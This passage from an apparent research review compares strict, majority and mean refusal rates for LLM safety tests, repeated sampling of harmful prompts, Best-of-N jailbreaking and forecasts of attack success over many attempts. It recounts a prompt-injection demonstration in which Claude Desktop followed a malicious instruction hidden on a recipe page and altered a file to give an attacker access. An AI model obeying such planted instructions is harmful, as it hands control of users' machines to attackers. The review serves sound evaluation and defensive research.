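Halloran uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to show how the choice of rule could change a release decision. Suppose a developer releases a model only if its safety score is at least 60%. With RAG-Pref, this model would pass under the majority rule (66.1%) and the mean (64.3%) but fail under the strict rule (19.3%).

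The example shows that a threshold has no fixed meaning until the developer chooses a rule and, for the strict rule, the number of samples per prompt. With one response per prompt instead of ten, the expected strict refusal rate would have equaled the mean, 64.3%, and the model would have passed.

The passes are also less certain than the failure. As an estimate of how the model would handle similar requests outside the test, the majority rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, because the test has 109 prompts. A score of 66.1% is only weak evidence that the true rate is above the 60% threshold. The strict refusal rate is more than ten standard errors below that threshold.

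For Llama-3.1-8B with both remedies, the choice of rule would make no difference to this decision, because all three rates are above 60%.

### The same task a year later, with only the mean

Halloran (2026) tested five of the models on the same task again in *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*. Halloran again drew ten responses per prompt and could have calculated the strict refusal rate, but the paper reports only the mean. For Llama-3.1-8B with RAG-Pref, the mean refusal rate was 95%. The strict rate for the same model and remedy in the 2025 paper was 73.4%.

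Readers could not work out that figure from the 2026 paper alone. With ten independent samples per prompt, a mean of 95% is compatible with an expected strict rate anywhere from 59.9% to 95%. The range is much wider for weaker models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with RAG-Pref has a mean of 59%, so its expected strict rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 59%.

The missing strict rates could also affect comparisons between remedies. The 2026 paper adds OPAD, a method that adjusts token probabilities while the model generates its response. On the original Llama-3.2-1B, OPAD reached a mean refusal rate of 0.59 and RAG-Pref reached 0.28. If OPAD's refusals were spread evenly over the prompts and RAG-Pref's were concentrated on a few, RAG-Pref would have the higher strict rate.

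Together, the two papers show how the mean and strict refusal rates changed as the models improved. Combining their results is reasonable because the means agree where both papers report them (97% and 0.97 for one model, 64.3% and 0.64 for the other). The original DeepSeek model's strict rate of 1.8%, or two prompts, is inferred from Halloran's report that RAG-Pref raised it more than tenfold to 19.3%, or 21 prompts.

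| Model | Remedy | Mean | Strict | Gap, mean minus strict (points) | Ratio, mean to strict |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 35% | 23.8% | 11 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 43% | 34% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RAG-Pref | 95% | 73.4% | 22 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 97% | 79.8% | 17 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 16% | 1.8% | 14 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | RAG-Pref | 64% | 19.3% | 45 | 3.3 |
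| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Both | 68% | 24.8% | 43 | 2.7 |

Halloran wrote in 2025 that the gap between the rules had narrowed as strict refusal improved. That is true of the ratios in the table, but for both models the gap in percentage points was wider with both remedies than with neither.

The two models in the table also spread their refusals differently across prompts. If the original Llama-3.1-8B had refused every prompt with the same 35% probability, it would almost never have refused one ten times in a row. It did so on 23.8% of prompts, and those prompts accounted for about two thirds of its refusals. With both remedies, the model was much closer to an even spread. A uniform 97% chance of refusal would give a strict rate of 73.7%, and the actual rate was 79.8%.

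### What the average ratios conceal

A few models with very low strict rates can dominate the average ratios of 3 and 4.1 for the original models, so a typical model's mean refusal rate may not be about four times its strict rate. The ratio of mean to strict rate was 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 8.7 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The DeepSeek model refused only two prompts ten times out of ten. If it had refused three that consistently, its ratio would have fallen to 5.8.

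Averaging the rates across models before dividing gives less weight to models with low strict rates. For the two models in the table with RAG-Pref, the ratio of mean rate to strict rate averages 2.3, but dividing the average mean rate by the average strict rate gives 1.7.

The ratios also did not fall steadily as the models improved, although they would have if each model had refused every prompt with the same probability. The ratio of majority to strict refusal rates was 3.0 for the original models, 2.7 with DPO, 3.8 with RAG-Pref, and 2.5 with both.

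The DeepSeek model's results may explain why RAG-Pref raised the ratio. The model's mean refusal rate rose from 16% to 64%, but many of the new refusals were for prompts it still sometimes answered. With RAG-Pref, it refused 21 prompts every time and another 51 between six and nine times out of ten. Those 51 count towards the majority rate but not the strict rate.

The choice of rule also affects how large an improvement looks. RAG-Pref raised the DeepSeek model's mean refusal rate fourfold and its strict rate more than tenfold, but the mean rose by 48 percentage points and the strict rate by only 17. The 2025 paper reports that strict refusal improved by an average of 87% with DPO, 247% with RAG-Pref and 465% with both. Because these figures are averages of ratios, a model that goes from two strict refusals to 21 raises them far more than one that goes from 26 to 80.

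A more basic problem is that the paper's average strict refusal rates conflict with its results for individual models. Halloran gives averages of 8.5% for the original models, 6.7% with DPO, 12.2% with RAG-Pref and 24.1% with both. With DPO, Llama-3.1-8B had a strict rate of 34% and Llama-3.2-1B had a rate of 23.9%. Even if the other six models had never refused, these two would bring the average to 7.2%, above the stated 6.7%. The stated averages also imply that DPO made the models worse overall, although Halloran reports that most of them improved.

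The average for RAG-Pref also looks too low. If eight models average 12.2%, their rates add up to 97.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B account for 92.7 of those, which leaves about five for the other six models combined. The stated average of 8.5% before RAG-Pref implies that the same six had a combined total of about 42 points. RAG-Pref would have had to eliminate most of their strict refusals, yet Halloran reports that it improved every model.

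The rates for individual models are more trustworthy than these averages, since most of them correspond to whole numbers of prompts and their means agree with the later paper.

### Why one compliant response can matter

Halloran argues for the strict rule because a model with tools, such as access to files, can do damage itself in a single response, whereas a harmful answer in a chat is text that someone still has to use.

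The 2025 paper demonstrates this with Claude Desktop, an Anthropic application running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Halloran placed a malicious instruction at the bottom of a web page with a chilli recipe and asked Claude to store the page in a searchable database. When Halloran later searched the database for a topic the instruction mentioned, Claude changed a file in a way that gave an attacker access to the computer. In another demonstration, Claude noted that the text looked suspicious but followed it anyway, after the user had given permission to perform whatever actions the search returned.

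One such response is enough to lose control of the machine, even if the model refuses the other nine times. Halloran therefore recommends the strict rule for attacks on tool-using models and warns that the mean and majority rules "drastically oversell security".

Later work on agents supports the premise. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between chat, where any harm passes through the user, and agents that act directly. All 19 open-weight models in that study tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats irreversible actions taken without human confirmation, such as payments, as especially serious errors. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes checking each tool call before it runs, notes that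 later reasoning cannot repair an irreversible mistake.

These arguments establish that a single compliant response can be very harmful, but not how many attempts an attacker will have, and the strict refusal rate depends on that number. An attacker who gets only one attempt faces the mean refusal rate, however much damage a success would do.

The web-page attack falls between a single attempt and a repeated one. Each reader's model may encounter the instruction only once, but the page can reach many readers. If 1,000 models each had a 3% chance of complying, about 30 would do so. Unlike the strict rate, the mean refusal rate gives this estimate directly. But an attacker who needs only one victim would almost certainly find one. The strict rule exposes this kind of risk, which can be easy to overlook when the mean is 97%.

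The majority rule is harder to defend for tool-using models, because an ordinary agent draws one response and acts on it. The rule would describe a system that drew several responses and acted only if most of them complied with the request.

### How far the results extend

The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. All were available by early 2025, so their refusal rates and the gaps between the rules are a poor guide to current models.

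Halloran also used only one tool server. The malicious and harmless test requests came from the same process as the training examples, so both remedies may be less effective against attacks that do not resemble those examples. In the main test, the malicious requests came directly from the user, so the results do not measure how often a model would obey an instruction hidden in a web page.

Some of the requests are also ambiguous. A system administrator might have a good reason to search log files for exposed credentials, and the wording alone doesn't show who is asking. Halloran labels such requests as malicious because they derive from known attacks. A model that helped with one of them may have recognized the risk but judged that the user was probably legitimate.

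Most importantly, the study measured refusals, not completed attacks. A small model can agree to a request and then use the wrong tool or stop halfway. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves open whether the tool commands would achieve the original attacks. Llama-3.1-8B failed 22 prompts under the strict rule because each had at least one non-refusal, but fewer might have led to a takeover.

Refusal counts can also be too high. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite only a lack of the necessary tools. Its judge could count both as refusals. If some of the refusals in Halloran's test cited only missing tools, the models would look more cautious than they were.

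### Harmless requests

Halloran also ran the 171 harmless requests to check whether the remedies made the models refuse too much. Every model had a near-perfect strict acceptance rate with or without the remedies. On its face, the result shows that the remedies added refusals without making the models refuse more ordinary file tasks.

The way Halloran chose the judge weakens that evidence. One criterion was that the judge give a strict acceptance rate of 100% on these same 171 requests. Halloran rejected other judges because they labelled harmless responses as refusals, which was reasonable if those labels were wrong. But because the judge was selected for finding no refusals in this test set, its results aren't independent evidence that the set contains none.

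The rechecking procedure was biased in the same direction. When the classifier labelled all ten responses to a harmless request as refusals, the larger model reviewed them, which could only raise the acceptance rate. When the classifier found no refusals among the responses to a malicious request, the larger model reviewed those too, which could only raise the refusal rate.

The harmless requests may also have been easy to recognise as harmless. Claude wrote them as examples of useful things to do with each tool, while playing roles such as a business executive or a college student, and Halloran checked them by hand. A harder test would include legitimate requests that resemble the attacks, such as an administrator's request to search for exposed passwords.

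The 2026 paper doesn't test harmless tool requests. Halloran instead measured general helpfulness on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, using differently trained versions of Llama 3 8B. RAG-Pref raised most of the scores, but chat benchmarks can't show whether a model with file tools has started to refuse ordinary users' requests.

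## Repeated sampling of plain harmful requests

The strict and majority refusal rates differ only on mixed prompts, which draw both refusals and non-refusals. Several studies have measured how common these prompts are by sending a model the same harmful request many times, without rewording it or adding text to get past the model's training. In Larsen's tests of four small open models, about 18% of prompts were mixed.

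### How many prompts are mixed

Larsen sent the 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 responses as REFUSE, PARTIAL or COMPLY.

The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of these changes were only between full and partial compliance, so Larsen also recounted the results with just two labels, refusal and non-refusal. On average, 17.8% of prompts received both labels when partial answers counted as non-refusals, and 11.4% did when they counted as refusals.

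Larsen does not report strict refusal rates, but the published figures put limits on them. A prompt whose label changed can't have drawn 20 refusals, so the strict rate is at most the share of prompts whose label stayed the same. It also can't exceed the mean refusal rate. The lower limit comes from assuming that every prompt whose label changed drew 19 refusals out of 20, the most possible.

| Model | Mean refusal rate | Prompts whose label changed | Possible strict rate, 20 responses | Gap, mean minus strict (points) |
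|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 66.2% to 72.3% | 20 to 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 56.3% to 73.7% | 8 to 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 53.4% to 72.7% | 7 to 26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 61.0% to 78.5% | 0 to 17 |

Qwen3-8B refused more often than Gemma-3-12B but less consistently. Its mean refusal rate was 14 points higher, but its gap was wider even with each model's strict rate set at the end of its range that most favours Qwen. The ranges don't establish which model had the higher strict rate. Nearly nine in ten of Qwen's non-refusals were partial answers, so much of its inconsistency was between refusing and giving limited information with warnings. Gemma's consistency isn't necessarily a sign of safety, because a model that complies with a prompt all 20 times is also consistent.

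On 7% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, only one or two of the 20 responses had a different label from the rest, which was just enough for the prompt to count as changed. If the other 18 or 19 responses were refusals, the prompt passes the majority rule but fails the strict rule.

Full compliance was more concentrated. At least one of the 20 responses fully complied on 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13%. Larsen's label counts imply that about 6% of all responses fully complied. If full compliance had been equally likely on every combination, about 72% of them would have included at least one such response. On half of the 454, an attacker would need an average of two attempts or fewer to get a full answer. A few samples would therefore usually be enough to find the prompts that draw one.

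### Which requests waver

Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 topics by keyword and called a prompt unstable if its most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89.3% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts, 20% of misinformation prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all.

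The order of the topics is more reliable than the exact percentages. Copyright, hacking and misinformation alone would account for 132 unstable prompts, but Larsen's highest total for any one model is about 125. Some prompts may have matched the keywords for more than one topic.

The wording of a request had a weaker effect. Prompts with obvious danger words such as "bomb" or "kill" drew slightly steadier responses, and prompts with several sentences drew slightly less steady ones. Larsen also found that the prompts with the most compliance drew the least steady responses. Part of that correlation follows from how the two measures are calculated, since a prompt that a model always refuses has zero compliance and perfect stability.

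The mix of topics can therefore change the gap between the strict and majority-vote refusal rates. Copyright requests made up 13% of Larsen's prompts, and a strict refusal rate gives a reproduced song lyric the same weight as instructions for a weapon. A tester who adds copyright prompts will probably report a lower strict rate but learn nothing about the more dangerous requests. Reporting the strict rate by topic avoids this problem.

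### How many samples the majority rule needs

Larsen also used Llama-3.1-8B to estimate how many responses a tester needs per prompt. For each prompt, Larsen treated the most common label among the 20 responses as correct, then drew smaller sets from the same 20 and checked whether their most common label matched it. A single response matched 92.5% of the time, three responses 95.1% and ten responses 97.8%.

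When Larsen compared responses only with others at the same temperature, a single response matched the full set of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen recommends one response at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten for tests that combine several temperatures. The evidence for high temperatures is thin. Each temperature had only five responses, and those five were also the standard for comparison, so the data can't show whether five would be enough.

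This advice applies to the majority rule, not the strict one. Suppose a model refuses a prompt in 19 of 20 responses. Any three of the 20 will be mostly refusals, so three are enough to find the majority label. But three responses will include the single non-refusal only 15% of the time, and ten will include it half the time. A tester who followed Larsen's advice would usually record this prompt as refused every time.

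The strict rule also has no equivalent of Larsen's correct label, because the strict rate depends on how many responses a tester draws. That number should match the number of attempts that matter.

Even for the majority rule, the match is only approximate, because the most common of three labels may cover half the responses or fewer. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers. The most common label was REFUSE, but the majority rule would not count the prompt as refused, because it requires more than ten refusals out of 20.

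### From three samples to a hundred

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared a shallow test with a deep one on the same prompts. The method borrows from engineering, where manufacturers run a component under stress to find faults sooner. Broadwater took about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and Gemma 3N E4B) answered each prompt at temperature zero, three times for the shallow test and then 100 times for the deep one.

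Broadwater reports the share of prompts with no failures, which is a strict rate based on failures rather than non-refusals. A failure could be a harmful response, a response that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request, or gibberish. For all four models, the share of failure-free prompts was lower with 100 responses per prompt than with three. Some prompts that looked safe after three responses were therefore mixed.

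*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a companion paper, reports a shallow test with three responses for each combination of prompt and model. Across the four models, 85.6% of individual responses were free of failure, and 81.7% of combinations had no failures in three responses. If every combination had been equally likely to fail, only about 63% would have passed all three times. Most failures therefore came from a small group of prompts, some of which failed every time.

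A strict rate can fall much further with 100 responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test of 50 harmful requests, each sent 100 times without changes. Single responses rarely succeeded, but manual inspection showed that about 42% of the requests drew at least one successful harmful answer. A cruder method, which looked for common refusal phrases, found at least one response without such a phrase for every request. The strict rate was therefore about 58% by manual inspection and zero by the cruder method.

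Broadwater also argues that deeper testing changes how models compare. In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978. In the deep test, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's were failures.

The number of samples probably explains only part of this contrast. The shallow score gives half credit to a response that neither clearly refuses nor causes harm, while the failure rate gives it none. Applying the shallow test's scoring to the deep test's labels gives 0.924 for GPT-OSS and 0.876 for Gemma. Sampling more responses to the same prompts does not change the expected average, so Gemma's drop from 0.978 to 0.876 suggests that the tests also differed in something else, such as the method for judging or combining responses.

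The comparison also depends on the definition of failure. The table shows the share of responses that failed in the deep test.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio, Gemma to GPT-OSS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful responses and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gemma often failed to refuse clearly, and GPT-OSS sometimes produced gibberish, so each wider definition counts against a different model. Broadwater calls the narrowest definition "strict", but every figure in the table is an average over responses.

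The companion paper makes the stronger claim that several models changed places in the safety ranking as the number of responses grew. It does not list the ranks, so the claim is hard to assess. It also reports that failure rates differed by up to a factor of two among models with similar benchmark scores. It gives the number of prompts as about 225, which the first paper uses only as a hypothetical figure for calculating costs.

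Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 responses per prompt. This range applies to the mean failure rate, not to the strict rate.

### Whether temperature makes refusals less steady

Larsen and Broadwater appear to disagree about temperature. In Larsen's tests, higher temperatures made labels change more often. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed among five responses at a single temperature.

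| Temperature | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | **7.8%** |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | **13.9%** |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | **16.8%** |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | **19.4%** |

About half of the average increase came between temperatures of 0 and 0.3. Another of Larsen's measures, the average share of responses with their prompt's most common label, fell only from 97.7% to 94.2%. An occasional different response barely affects that average but is enough to make the whole prompt count as changed.

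Labels changed even at temperature zero. Llama gave the same text all five times on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 did so on 17.6%. Inconsistent judging also caused some of the label changes. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which tested plain and encoded prompts at temperature zero, found that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between repeated runs. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in the averages, but they would not in a strict rate calculated over all the runs.

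Broadwater found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 had little effect on the average failure rate for three of the four models. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so random sampling probably helped it avoid broken or repetitive text.

These findings are compatible, because Larsen counted prompts with any change and Broadwater averaged over responses. A higher temperature can make refusals less frequent on some prompts and more frequent on others, which leaves the average unchanged but produces more prompts with both refusals and non-refusals. Larsen's data fit this explanation, since full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0, although less coherent text may also have contributed. If the explanation is correct, temperature can affect the strict rate without changing the mean refusal rate.

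Broadwater's two papers are harder to reconcile. The companion paper describes the same four models and temperatures but says that failures rise with temperature. Failures did rise in a preliminary test of Gemma alone, from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. The first paper's comparison of all four models is better evidence because it used the same prompts and equal numbers of responses at each temperature.

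### How far the reasoning settles a refusal

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and random differences in that reasoning can determine whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) separated variation in the reasoning from variation in the answer. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, four open models each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers following each piece, for up to 25 answers per prompt from each model.

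A judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed, convincing answer. The researchers calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, first across all answers to a prompt and then across only the answers that followed the same reasoning.

| Model | Spread across all answers to a prompt | Spread with the same reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
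| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined the score. For the other three models, fixing the reasoning removed 38% to 49% of the spread in scores. Some of the remaining spread may come from differences in how detailed the answers were, since the score measures more than whether the model refused.

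Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for the point in the reasoning where the outcome became fixed. For each of two models, they chose 32 prompts on which different reasoning led to opposite outcomes. They then kept the reasoning up to a given sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. On the DeepSeek Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For a request about identity theft, an opening that began "someone is asking me" led to a refusal all 15 times, while one that began "I'm trying to figure out" almost always led to compliance. GPT-OSS-20B's outcome became fixed more gradually. Because they selected prompts on which the reasoning mattered most, these results don't show how a typical refusal forms.

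A tester who wants independent samples should therefore have the model reason afresh for every response. Suppose 80% of a model's reasoning samples lead to a refusal, and the answer always follows the reasoning. With 25 separate reasoning samples, the chance that all 25 responses are refusals is about 0.4%. With five reasoning samples and five answers to each, it is about 33%, because there are only five independent draws. Reusing the reasoning would make the strict refusal rate look much too high.

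### Making refusals repeatable at high temperatures

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested newer models and tried to stop high temperatures from weakening refusals. Their seven open models included Qwen3.8-27B and three from Google's Gemma 4 family. For each model, they selected the prompts it refused at temperature zero, then drew ten responses to each at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal.

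With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.0, between 3% and 17% of these prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses. At 2.0, between 15% and 38% did, and the share rose with temperature for every model. These temperatures are mostly higher than those in the other studies, so the results don't contradict Broadwater's finding of little change below 0.8.

Newer models were not always steadier. At a temperature of 1.0, the figure was 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, and 14.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The comparison is rough because each model had its own set of prompts and Llama's sampling used a different method for removing unlikely tokens. The researchers also turned off reasoning in the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 models. None of the studies in this section tested the leading commercial models of 2026, so they don't show how often those models refuse a plain harmful request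 in some samples but not others.

Refusal-gated decoding starts each response at temperature zero. Software compares the opening words with a list of phrases the model uses to refuse. If the text continues to match, the user receives the temperature-zero response. If it stops matching, the software discards the text and samples a new response at the high temperature. The method increased the typical response time by 2.2% to 4.3% on prompts the model did not refuse.

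Howard and colleagues report the mean separately for three prompt collections. The table averages those means, weighted by the number of prompts in each collection, and compares the result with the share of prompts for which none of the ten responses was a coherent non-refusal. All figures are for a temperature of 2.0.

| Model | Ordinary: mean | Ordinary: no non-refusals | Gap (points) | Gated: mean | Gated: no non-refusals | Gap (points) |
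|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.1% | 79.5% | 13.6 | 97.8% | 94.8% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.0% | 71.6% | 13.4 | 96.9% | 93.7% | 3.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87.0% | 61.8% | 25.2 | 97.0% | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.5% | 85.5% | 10.0 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 0.7 |

The method narrowed the gap for all four models, mainly by replacing ten random draws with the same refusal each time. The true gaps may be somewhat wider than the table shows, because garbled responses lower the mean but don't count as non-refusals in the other column. The remaining failures came from refusals the software did not recognise. For Qwen3.8-27B, the software missed about 10% of the refusals and sampled new responses instead, 28.5% of which were non-refusals.

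The percentages in the table leave out every harmful prompt that the model answered at temperature zero and include some harmless prompts that it refused by mistake, so they are not strict refusal rates for harmful prompts. Gated decoding does not make the model refuse the omitted harmful prompts. When the model mistakenly refuses a harmless prompt, ordinary sampling might produce a useful answer on a second attempt, but gated decoding will usually return the same refusal.

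## Repeated attack attempts and the strict rule

The strict refusal rate is closely related to ASR@k, the attack success rate at k attempts. If every attempt uses the same prompt and settings, and any non-refusal counts as a success, ASR@k and the strict refusal rate over k responses add up to 100%.

In Halloran's test, the strict refusal rate of 79.8% for Llama-3.1-8B with both remedies is equivalent to an ASR@10 of 20.2%, and its mean refusal rate of 97% is equivalent to an ASR@1 of 3%. The majority rate would be the right measure for an unusual attacker who gains nothing unless at least half of the attempts succeed.

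### Where the match breaks

In most attack studies, attempts vary the prompt and success requires harmful content, so the two rates no longer add up to 100%.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent a randomly altered version of the request at each attempt. After 500 attempts, the altered text prompts had succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests, depending on which of three models they tested. Those rates were 3.5 to 22 times as high as when they sent the original prompt 500 times. A strict refusal rate measured on the original prompts would have missed most of these failures.

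The formula still holds if each attempt uses a new random alteration of the request. The chance that all k attempts fail is then (1 − s)^k, where s is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over the possible alterations. The result describes the request across its possible alterations, not just one fixed prompt. The formula fails when an attacker uses earlier responses to choose the next prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, notes that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves of success against attempts, so such a curve depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

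The harm requirement usually makes ASR@k lower than the share of requests with at least one non-refusal. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had a judge score each response from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The scores formed three rough clusters: refusals below 0.1, incomplete or irrelevant answers between 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. The middle group accounts for the difference because its answers are neither refusals nor successful attacks. A few responses can be both. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found some that contained a refusal phrase but that its judge still counted as successful.

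ASR@k on unaltered prompts can still set an upper limit on the strict refusal rate. When Beyer and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1 8B without any attack, 46% of requests led to at least one harmful response within 50 samples, and 65% did within 1,000. If none of those responses also counted as a refusal, the strict refusal rate was at most 54% with 50 samples and 35% with 1,000.

The majority rule would miss many prompts that had already drawn a harmful response. Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had succeeded once and resent each one 100 times at a temperature of 1. The average share of harmful responses ranged from 14.9% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given the Gemini average, fewer than 30% of its prompts can have drawn harmful responses at least half the time, so a majority vote would have classed at least 70% of them as harmless.

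### Why success follows an approximate power law

Hughes and colleagues tested leading models of 2024 on 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 altered text prompts per request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the original requests on a single attempt. With altered prompts, the attacks succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the figures were 50% and 89%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are dated, but later studies still debate how the success rate rises with the number of attempts.

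That shape was close to a power law, −log(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants for each model. The two figures for Claude give a b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR@k) almost in half. By this law, the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be about 62%. The researchers also fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final rates, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

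Schaeffer and colleagues traced the power law to averaging the exponential curves of requests with very different success chances. In an invented test, a third of the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%. The table gives the share of requests that remain unbroken, meaning no attempt has succeeded. The last column gives the share if every request had the average chance of 3.7%.

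| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | All requests | All at 3.7% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 74.8% | 68.6% |
| 100 | <0.01% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 42.4% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | <0.01% | <0.01% | 36.8% | 12.3% | <0.01% |
| 10,000 | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

Each group's refusal rate falls quickly once the number of attempts exceeds the inverse of the attack's success chance for that group. Harder groups still have high refusal rates at that point, so the overall rate falls gradually until no harder group is left.

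A true power law requires ever harder requests in the right proportion. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent is b when the share of requests with a success chance below s is proportional to s^b for small s. With b = 0.28, the share of requests below 0.1% would be about half the share below 1%. Llama 3 8B lacked this tail of very hard requests. The attack succeeded on every request within the available attempts, and its success curve rose faster than a power law.

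### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues used this link to build a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the type of curve that described the spread of refusal probabilities in the earlier examples. For large k, the share of unbroken requests is then approximately

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have success chances near zero, so the unbroken share falls slowly.

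The method makes 100 attempts on each request and finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. To predict the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts, it multiplies the share measured at 100 attempts by (100/k)^α. If 30% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and α was 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts would be 30% × 0.1^0.4, or about 12%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. SABER's average error at 1,000 attempts was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. The plug-in estimate assumes that attacks on a request will never succeed if 100 attempts have failed. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that 100 attempts will all fail and only a 37% chance that 1,000 will.

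SABER underestimated the attack success rate in nine of the 12 combinations, which made the model look safer than it was. Its largest error was predicting 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%, though the plug-in estimate for that case was further off, at 67.0%. SABER's average error also grew with fewer requests, from 1.7 points with all 159 to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had developed a similar method by examining why simpler forecasts fail. The usual approach fits a straight line to success rates at several values of k on logarithmic axes. Those rates come from the same responses, so their errors are related, and some rates are more precise than others. The line can also rise above a success rate of 100%. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution to the success counts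 and compared its predictions with data sets that had 10,000 samples per problem. Their method was the most accurate of those they compared.

They also recommend using more samples on the requests least likely to succeed. A request with a 25% success chance and one with a 75% chance will both almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, so distinguishing them adds little to a forecast for large k. Their method assumes a fixed success chance for each request, so it doesn't cover attacks that adapt to earlier responses.

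### The case against a clean power law

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that no single exponent describes the curve. Biroli attacked two small Qwen2.5 models with 10,000 altered prompts for each of 400 requests. Measured point by point along the curve, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

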